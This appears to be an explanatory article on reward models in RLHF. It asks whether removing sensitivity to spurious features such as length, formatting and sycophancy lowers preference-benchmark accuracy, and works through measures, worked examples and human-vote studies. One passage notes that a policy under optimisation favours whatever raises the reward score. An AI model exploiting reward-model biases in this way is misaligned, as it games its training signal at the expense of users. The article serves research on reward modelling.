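# Does removing a reward model's sensitivity to spurious features lower its accuracy on preference benchmarks?

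## What is a reward model, and what counts as a spurious feature?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of chat assistants need reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these preferences, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

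Many reward models also give higher scores to answers that are longer, use bold text and lists, sound confident or agree with the user. Developers try to remove that sensitivity. Whether the reward model then gets worse at ranking answers depends partly on what one counts as a bias and how one measures it.

### Training on pairs of answers

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person (or, often now, another language model) chose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction: developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then fit the model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952.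 With r_A and r_B for the scores of answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that a person prefers A. The training loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice, which is about 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit this pair equally well. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score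 of another answer to the same prompt.

A preference label records which answer was chosen but not why. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, whether or not anyone chose an answer for its length. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) attribute this defect to both the data, in which surface cues do predict the chosen answer, and a learning process that exploits those cues. More data of the same kind may not help. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, however large the sample, so a spurious feature and a relevant one can look identical in the data.

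Developers test the finished reward model on a preference benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers labelled better or worse. They usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so scoring the preferred answer 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher.

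### How the scores reach a language model

The policy is the language model that developers train with the reward model's scores, or whose answers they select using those scores. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes answers more probable when they score above a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A reward model can still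 affect DPO, because developers often use one to determine which answer in each pair counts as chosen.

### Spurious features and partly informative ones

A spurious feature is a property of an answer that changes the reward model's score but does not itself make the answer better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states that spurious factors, such as length or stylistic bias, have no causal influence on the true reward, and that a robust reward model's score should therefore not change when only these factors change.

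Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, illustrate five such features with answers to a question about what exercise does for health. The plain answer is one sentence on the heart, the muscles and stress. A verbose version spreads the same benefits over several clauses about aerobic activity and cortisol, and another version puts them in a numbered list. A jargon-laden version uses terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis", a sycophantic one opens by congratulating the user on an insightful question, and a vague one says only that exercise supports health and enhances well-being. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look at other features. They count exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and bold-text markers, and measure how many of the answer's words also appear in the prompt.

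Length is hard to classify because a longer answer may contain only padding, or it may include a necessary step or warning that a shorter one omits. Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature relative to a fixed list of features and a fixed collection of answers. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on its value once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. If longer answers in the collection tend to be more complete, and completeness is not on the list, length counts as relevant. Features like this, which correlate with quality in the data but are not part of it, are partly informative.

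This distinction predates the current reward models. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He separated features that are irrelevant to a label from features that the label partly depends on, and argued that the second kind is more common in language tasks. It is wrong to require that a prediction never change with a feature of the second kind, because the correct label sometimes changes with it.

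Statistics alone cannot separate spurious features from legitimate ones. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive labels. A review stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but not if "greasy" replaces "amazing". Only someone who knows what the words mean can predict this, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without this domain knowledge. Length is like "pizza" when the extra words are padding and like "amazing" when the user asked for detail, so a single rule about length has to cover both cases.

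### Debiasing and overcorrection

Debiasing is any change to the data, training, weights or scores that aims to reduce a reward model's response to a spurious feature. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each unit of the feature. If the score rises by 0.5 for every hundred words of padding, subtracting 0.5 per hundred words makes the model neutral towards padding. Subtracting 0.8 leaves a penalty of 0.3 per hundred words, so a short wrong answer may score higher than a long correct one.

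Overcorrection is debiasing that goes past neutral, so that the model penalises the feature or loses real signal about quality. Lamparth and colleagues trace it to two causes. The correction may be too large, in which case a smaller one repairs the damage. Or it may remove the informative part of a partly informative feature, in which case rescaling the correction does not generally recover the lost signal.

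Researchers define neutrality differently, so a reward model that is neutral by one standard can be biased by another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) want length to make no difference to the score once the correctness of the answer is held fixed, though scores may still be related to length overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human judgement as the standard. If people choose the list-formatted version of an answer in, say, 60% of cases, a good reward model should favour it about as often.

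### Bias-aligned, bias-conflicting and matched pairs

Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, with bold phrases and several paragraphs, and attributes the colour to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. The other says in two plain sentences that the tree stops producing chlorophyll and other pigments become visible. A careful annotator would prefer the short answer. The pair is called bias-conflicting because the rejected answer has more of the spurious feature. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the long wrong answer at −3.0312 and the short right one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong answer a 50.4% probability of being preferred, but the pair still counts as a full error in pairwise accuracy.

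If the long, formatted answer is instead the one that explains chlorophyll, and the short one blames the hormone, the preferred answer has more of the feature and the pair is bias-aligned. If both answers are two plain sentences, or both are long and formatted, the pair is matched, and the feature doesn't distinguish them. A reward model that scored by length alone would get every bias-aligned pair right and every bias-conflicting pair wrong, so its accuracy would depend heavily on the mix of pairs in the benchmark.

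Shinoda and colleagues call a benchmark's bias-aligned pairs its biased subset and its bias-conflicting pairs its unbiased subset. Wang and colleagues use the labels of the benchmark RM-Bench, where Easy pairs are bias-aligned, Normal pairs are matched, and Hard pairs are bias-conflicting.

### Two measures of bias

The older way to detect a bias is to correlate scores with the feature across many answers. Shen and colleagues, in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), plotted score against length for 4,000 language model outputs and took the strong association as evidence of length bias. For a feature that is either present or absent, the equivalent is the average score of answers with the feature minus the average score of answers without it.

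The correlation depends on which answers are included. Pooling answers from many prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and Fein and colleagues warn that a correction may not work there even if it passes a check on pooled answers.

The other measure is how much the score changes when an answer is rewritten so that only the feature differs. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an average treatment effect, which is the mean of the score with the feature minus the score without it, with everything else in the answer equal. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a simpler summary, the skew rate, which is the share of rewritten pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher.

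The two measures can disagree because features are correlated in real data. Eisenstein showed, for sentiment labels in a toy grammar, that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it. Two invented reward models show that both cases also apply to reward models. Each gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one of them also adds 1 point for a long answer.

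| | Model that ignores length | Model that rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a long answer | 0 | 1 |
| Long answers that are correct in the test data | 75% | 25% |
| Short answers that are correct in the test data | 25% | 75% |
| Average score, long answers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average score, short answers | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bias by difference of averages | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bias by rewriting length only | 0 | 1.0 |

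A developer who relied on the difference of averages would subtract a point from the length-blind model's score for every long answer. The bias would fall to zero on this correlation measure, but the model, which previously ignored length, would now penalise it in every comparison between a long and a short answer.

The language model that does the rewriting tends to change more than it should. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, using a feature that should not affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, but the rewriter had also corrected the typos. Comparing these two scores would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore have the rewrite itself rewritten to restore the original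 feature, and compare the two rewrites. Here the second rewrite began with a vowel, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect for this review is zero.

The double rewrite assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's own effect. It also doesn't specify what the rewriter should do, and Reber and colleagues accept that different instructions produce different interventions. This ambiguity is serious for length, because an answer can be made longer by repeating points or by adding facts. A reward model that scores both kinds of added length alike has a different fault from one that rewards only the added facts.

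### The dispute

Some researchers, including Shinoda and colleagues and Fein and colleagues, report that debiasing can preserve or even raise benchmark accuracy. Others report that it lowers accuracy, and attribute the loss to the real information that length and style carry about quality. Fein and colleagues themselves cite Bu and colleagues, who observed that length corrections often overshoot and lead to poor downstream performance.

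## Why could removing a spurious feature lower accuracy?

Among unmatched pairs, debiasing usually lowers accuracy on the bias-aligned ones and raises it on the bias-conflicting ones. For example, weakening a reward model's response to length reduces both the help length gave on bias-aligned pairs and the errors it caused on bias-conflicting pairs. The effect on total accuracy therefore depends on the size of each change and on how many pairs of each kind the test set contains.

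### The break-even share

Suppose debiasing loses L percentage points on bias-aligned pairs and gains G points on bias-conflicting pairs. If a share a of the test pairs is bias-aligned and the rest are bias-conflicting, then

change in total accuracy = (1 − a)G − aL.

This is positive only when a is below G/(G + L).

For example, debiasing might lower a reward model's accuracy from 90% to 80% on aligned pairs and raise it from 50% to 66% on conflicting pairs. The loss L is then 10 points and the gain G is 16, so the break-even share of aligned pairs is 16/26, or about 61.5%.

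| Bias-aligned share of the test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66.0% | 71.6% | +5.6 |
| 60% | 74.0% | 74.4% | +0.4 |
| 70% | 78.0% | 75.8% | −2.2 |

The model and the correction are the same in every row. Adding matched pairs shrinks the change in overall accuracy but cannot reverse its sign, as long as accuracy on the matched pairs does not change.

The same correction can produce very different break-even shares in different models. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of two reward models and tested them on the preference benchmark RewardBench. FsfairX's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and rose by 7.2 where it was shorter, so its break-even share was 81%. GRM, a smaller model, lost 1.8 points and gained 1.7, for a break-even share of 48%. GRM had little to gain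 because it was already almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Total accuracy rose by 3.0 points for FsfairX and 0.2 for GRM, roughly what the formula gives if a little under half of the pairs are bias-aligned.

In an image experiment, by contrast, removing a spurious feature lowered total accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a small network to name the left one. The right digit matched the left in 90% of cases, and its label was the spurious feature. Without that label, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when they differed. The loss and gain would cancel out if about 86% of the pairs matched. Because 90% did, total accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%.

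A reward model that favors longer answers gets aligned pairs, where the longer answer is better, right even when it can't judge quality. Part of any accuracy it loses on those pairs when the bias is removed was therefore luck. If length is unrelated to quality, the bias causes equally many errors on conflicting pairs, where the shorter answer is better, so removing it should not change overall accuracy. A net loss on such a balanced mix must have another cause, such as damage to other signals the model uses. On ordinary data, the removed feature may also have carried information about quality.

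### Discarding a partly informative feature

A Gaussian example quantifies that second possibility. It uses the differences between the two answers in each pair in true quality, content (correctness and completeness, as far as the reward model can detect them) and length. These differences are jointly normal, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Content has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and length has a correlation of 0.3. Content and length are independent among pairs with the same quality difference, but across all pairs their correlation is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 because both correlate with quality.

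The label goes to the answer of higher quality. A score whose difference correlates r with quality picks that answer with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The best linear score gives content a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.16. Its squared correlation with quality is (0.7² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.21²) = 0.514, so its correlation r is 0.717. A score that ignores length uses content alone and has r = 0.7. A score that is uncorrelated with length must be content minus 0.21 times length, or a multiple of that. Its r is (0.7 − 0.21 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.21²) = 0.652.

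| | Uses both | Ignores length | Uncorrelated with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | 0.717 | 0.700 | 0.652 |
| Correlation with length | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 75.5% | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy, bias-aligned pairs | 82.8% | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, bias-conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 72.3% | 78.0% |

Ignoring length lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, because length carries a little information about quality that content does not. Forcing the score's correlation with length to zero lowers accuracy by 2.9 points. By the break-even formula, ignoring length lowers accuracy when more than about 54% of pairs are bias-aligned. In this example 59.7% are, since picking the longer answer would be right that often. On a test set with equally many aligned and conflicting pairs, the score that ignores length would be more accurate than the first score, at 74.3% versus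 73.7%.

In the last two rows, the score that ignores length is still 4 points more accurate on aligned pairs than on the other subset, because the longer answer in aligned pairs tends to have better content. A developer who tuned a correction until accuracy was equal on the two subsets would therefore end up penalizing length, so equal accuracy is not a sign of neutrality.

The comparison assumes a reward model that starts with the best weight on length for the test data. A model trained on data where length predicts the label more strongly may give length too much weight. If it weighted length as heavily as content, its accuracy would be 72.2%, and ignoring length would raise it by 2.5 points. In this example, ignoring length lowers accuracy only when the starting weight on length is positive and less than about 0.54 times the weight on content. Removing sensitivity to a partly informative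 feature can thus raise one reward model's accuracy and lower another's on the same benchmark.

### Ignoring a feature and being independent of it

The second and third scores in the table could each count as debiased, depending on how bias is measured. The second is neutral by the rewriting measure, as long as the rewriter adds only padding, and the third is neutral by the correlation measure.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines neutrality under rewriting. X(z) is the text as it would have been if the feature Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Statistical independence is instead a property of a population, and means that the distribution of scores is the same at every value of Z.

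Forcing a score to be independent of a feature can lower accuracy even when the feature is strictly spurious. Suppose length in the Gaussian example relates to quality only through content, which lowers its correlation with quality to 0.147. Length then adds no information about quality once content is known, so ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy. Forcing the score to be uncorrelated with length still reduces accuracy from 74.7% to 74.0%, because the score can no longer use the part of content that correlates with length.

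Developers nevertheless often enforce independence, because they can check it on ordinary data, whereas checking invariance requires altered versions of the texts, which ordinary data doesn't include. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links the feature and the label, the prediction must be independent of the feature overall. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating before writing, the prediction must be independent of the feature among texts with the same label. This second condition also applies when the text causes the label but the association between feature and label is purely spurious and comes only from how the sample was selected.

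The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary. In the Gaussian example, content alone is independent of length once quality is fixed, so it meets the within-label condition. Imposing the overall condition on it lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, the difference between the second and third scores.

Veitch and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy in an experiment on product reviews. They marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the star rating, then trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. They measured the share of predictions that flipped when the marks changed. The penalty that fitted the data cut this share to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The mismatched penalty cut it no lower than 2.8%, and accuracy was very low when invariance was strong.

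The definition of invariance carries over to reward models unchanged, but the independence conditions carry over less well. Annotators read two answers before choosing, so the text causes the label, which seems to call for overall independence. But the proof assumes that the part of the text the feature does not affect is also statistically independent of the feature. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation and warn that the procedure discards too much when a common cause links the two. Preference data can easily contain such a cause. If a stronger language model writes answers that are both longer and more often correct, length and correctness are correlated although neither causes the other.

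Some work on reward models still enforces independence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the training loss when the distribution of scores differs between bins. They acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance, and also test a version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, go further. They define the bias-free part of an answer as the largest set of hidden variables that are independent of the spurious feature, and treat a reward model built on those variables as counterfactually invariant. When the spurious feature is length, this definition counts any sign of quality that varies with length as bias, and the reward model loses it.

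Subtracting a feature's fitted regression term can enforce either property, depending on which other variables the regression includes. Regressing the content-only score on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.21, and subtracting the fitted length term produces the third score. If the regression also includes content, the coefficient on length is zero, so the correction leaves the score unchanged. Developers rarely have a separate measurement of content to include. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such coefficients describe association, and that estimating a feature's direct causal effect would require interventions or strong assumptions that preference data do not justify.

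True invariance can also lower accuracy. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the added detail, even if detail is useful in every setting where the predictor is used. A reward model has the same problem whenever shortening an answer means leaving out a step.

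### Entangled representations and excessive corrections

In the Gaussian example, the developer can read content and length separately, but in a reward model the same activations may respond to both. For example, an activation might rise by 1 when an answer gains a hundred words of padding, and also by 1 when it gains a missing step of a proof. Holding that activation constant removes the response to both. Accuracy can then fall even on test data where length is unrelated to quality.

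Removing a spurious feature can also remove useful information. Khani and Liang list this as a known reason for accuracy losses, especially in methods that learn a new representation uncorrelated with the spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from image recognition, a method called HEX that projects texture out of a classifier's representation. Its developers reported that their measure of texture also captured some of what the images depicted, and that accuracy dropped when the projection removed that information. How much reward models mix quality with a given bias has to be measured.

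A correction can also be too large. If the developer in the Gaussian example subtracts k times length from the content score, accuracy falls from 74.7% at k = 0 to 72.6% at k = 0.21, 68.1% at k = 0.5 and 60.3% at k = 1. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that existing length corrections penalise long answers more than necessary.

Too strong a penalty can make a predictor useless. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier returned the same label for every input, which made it perfectly invariant. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would likewise have no length bias, but it could do no better than guess.

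### Whether more data removes the cost

If accuracy falls because information has been discarded, a larger training set will not help. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a classifier that has to withstand an adversary. In its data, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Many weak features each correlate only slightly with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. The adversary can shift every feature by a small amount, which is enough to make the weak ones correlate with the wrong label.

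Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. With p at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate against the adversary. A classifier that relies on the strong feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The gap is a property of the data, so it persists with unlimited training examples. It requires that the strong feature is imperfect and that the adversary can shift the weak features by at least twice their average lean. The pattern can reverse when training examples are scarce, as in digit recognition, where training against an adversary improved standard accuracy.

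Lamparth and colleagues apply the general lesson to reward models: making a model invariant to a predictive feature lowers its accuracy because of how the data are distributed. The numerical bound doesn't carry over, because nobody alters the answers in a preference benchmark to fool the reward model, and debiasing aims for a neutral response to length, which is easier than withstanding the worst possible change. A policy in training is closer to the adversary, since optimisation favours whatever raises the score.

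Khani and Liang found a different kind of accuracy loss, which more data can reduce. They studied noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features. In this setting, removing a spurious feature can raise the error even though the feature adds no information beyond the core features. In their smallest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

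Many sets of weights fit this one example, and the theory assumes that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that means a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it means 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which amounts to a weight of α on z₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with the spurious feature is closer whenever α lies between 0 and 4. The training data don't determine the weight on z₂, so using s can move it toward the correct value or away from it. Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature can raise or lower the error even if the data are balanced so that the feature and the target are independent in both training and test data.

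The theorem does not apply directly to real reward models, because their labels are noisy, their loss is different, and length is not a separate input that a developer could delete. The mechanism could still matter when preference data are scarce, since large networks also have many ways to fit a small training set. In the experiment with paired digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

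Khani and Liang also recovered much of the loss with unlabelled data. They used the original model to label new examples, then trained a model without the spurious feature on those labels. Accuracy on the paired digits returned to 92.7%. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the spurious features were identity terms such as "gay", removal had lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and the same method raised it only to 89.6%. Some annotators had marked harmless comments as toxic because of an identity term, and a model that doesn't use the term cannot reproduce those labels. Similarly, where annotators chose an answer for its length, a reward model that ignores length will sometimes score another answer higher, however much data it is trained on.

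### Debiasing without loss on ordinary data

The loss in accuracy also depends on how a method treats biased training examples. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) compared methods on classifiers for sentence pairs. One existing method, product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak model that uses only the biased features, so that the main model learns mostly from examples the weak one gets wrong. This raised accuracy from 61.1% to 69.2% on HANS, a test set in which shared words between the sentences are misleading. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set by 1.6 points, largely through errors on examples that could be classified correctly from the biased features alone. Those examples had contributed little to the main model's training, as if the training set had been smaller.

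Their own method, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but trains the model to be less confident on the biased ones. A teacher model, trained in the usual way, assigns a probability to each label. The method raises these probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to sum to one, where β is the weak model's probability for the correct label. A new model then learns from the softened probabilities. HANS accuracy rose to 69.1%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI development data stayed at 84.3%.

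Utama and colleagues did not test reward models, but the same step can be applied to them. With two answers and the Bradley–Terry formula, softening the probabilities multiplies the teacher's score difference by 1 − β, where β is the probability that the spurious feature alone gives the label. Suppose the teacher scores the preferred answer 2.0 higher. If length alone predicts the label with probability 0.8, the target difference becomes 0.4. If length points the other way and gives the label a probability of only 0.2, the target is 1.6. The sign never changes, so the method trains the model toward smaller differences on bias-aligned pairs without training it to reverse any of the rankings that pairwise accuracy counts.

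The method needs enough training examples that a model cannot solve using the biased features alone. On a set of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, the method lowered accuracy on true duplicates from 88.4% to 85.0%. A model could solve almost 80% of the training examples using word overlap alone, and in 53% of them the weak model was correct with a confidence above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to an even split, and the new model learned little from them. A reward model would have the same difficulty with a preference dataset in which the longer answer nearly always wins.

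## Do people themselves prefer longer and more formatted answers?

A reward model that ignores length and formatting will sometimes disagree with annotators who chose an answer for its length or formatting. How much accuracy the model loses as a result depends on how strongly people favour those features.

### How often the longer answer wins

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer answer on three open preference datasets. The rule matched the label for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where the labels come from votes on Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. It matched 63.1% in RLCD, but people did not label those pairs. A language model wrote one answer under a prompt for good behaviour and the other under a prompt for bad behaviour, and the first was automatically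 labelled as better.

Reward models trained on these datasets favoured length much more strongly than the labels did. Across eight answers to the same prompt, scores correlated with length at 0.72 for the WebGPT model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model's accuracy was 61.5%, less than 6 points above that of always picking the longer answer. When the models were confidently wrong about a training pair, they usually favoured the longer answer.

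Some of the longer answers may have won because a stronger model wrote them.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Its rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model with one strength per language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the formula, which separates the weight of length from the fact that some models are both stronger and wordier:

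P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f z_f).

Here β is a language model's strength, γ_f is the weight of style feature f, and z_f is the relative difference between the two answers on that feature. This difference is the count for A minus the count for B, divided by their sum and then standardised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

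The weight on length was 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes. The weights on lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for length. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

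More recent estimates come from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted the same kind of model to 127,092 French-language votes and added measures of vocabulary and readability. The table shows both sets of weights as the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Compar:IA, 2026 |
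|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +8.3% |
| Bold text | +1.9% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +2.4% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +3.1% | +1.7% (not significant) |

The sizes are not comparable across columns, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the absolute difference between answers instead of the relative one. The order of the features also depends on which other features the model includes. In the French data, length had the largest weight when the model contained only length and formatting. Its weight shrank once the model also included the share of distinct words, which falls automatically as a text gets longer.

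The preference for length levels off. Among shorter French answers, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among answers above the median length. But large differences in length still matter. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which uses a comparison platform with a different group of users, gives a win rate of 20% for answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival and 67% for those 2,000 tokens longer.

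All of these estimates are observational. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control would count part of that benefit as style.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that test ability without using votes. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, though it should have raised it if style were pure bias. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after they also controlled for length and language. These drops suggest that style carries some information about ability, but the evidence is weak because each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models and the confidence interval for the effect of controlling for formatting included zero on all seven.

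### Isolating the feature by rewriting

Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the presentation of answers while keeping their content roughly fixed, which is not possible with vote data alone. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. They then used the double rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make one version of each answer with more of the feature and one without it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human label. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, scored the same pairs.

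People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward models clearly favored them. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human label and at +0.36 with the reward models' choice. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues call this the miscalibration rate), compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

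The averages combine features with very different results. Disagreement between the reward models and people exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for list structure, where the reward models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often. The reward models picked the verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs. Each human rate is uncertain by several percentage points because it is based on 100 pairs with three votes each.

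### Why the votes and the rewrites seem to disagree

Both kinds of evidence indicate that people like lists. They conflict mainly on length, and four differences between the studies could contribute to this.

The first is what the extra words contain. The rewriter added padding, whereas longer answers in Chatbot Arena may add substance. People can dislike padding and still choose the longer of two natural answers most of the time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed the human correlations on 2,500 natural pairs from the Skywork collection and found about the same result for length as on the rewrites. But Skywork is an unusual sample of natural pairs, because it includes OffsetBias, a dataset built to counteract such biases.

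The questions differed too. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length with single-sentence questions, which often need only a short answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people put more weight on an answer's length when their prompt was longer.

People's preference for longer answers may also depend on how long the answers already are. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people each rated up to four answers to their own prompts on a scale of 1 to 100. An extra standard deviation of length added 5.56 points, more than any other feature they measured, including relevance to the prompt. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one could often add something useful. The median answer on Compar:IA was much longer, at 691 tokens.

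Finally, the studies differ in who judged the answers and under what conditions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA vote on answers to their own prompts, unpaid, and don't have to give a reason. For every feature except vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge answers to other people's questions. They asked the workers to pay close attention to content and formatting, and rejected work without a detailed justification. Having to justify a choice may make people less willing to reward padding, but someone who didn't ask the question may not know how much detail the asker wanted.

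In the French votes, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after one message and by 3.1% when the user had sent several, which hints that involvement matters. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways. Nobody has yet given the same pairs to both kinds of judge, which would separate the effect of the judges from that of the pairs.

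### Length as information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits what makes an answer win into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and grows with length. In the paper's experiments, length affected the verdicts of language model judges through information mass.

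On this account, people prefer longer answers partly because they want more information. The PRISM ratings support this. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Participants whose written comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight later on, and those who had asked for more detail gave it more. At least 24% of participants asked for longer answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. A reward model that treats length the same way for everyone, even by ignoring it, would therefore misjudge what some of them prefer.

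An answer can have more information mass without containing more useful information. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose a redundant answer to a simple question because the extra length increased the information mass.

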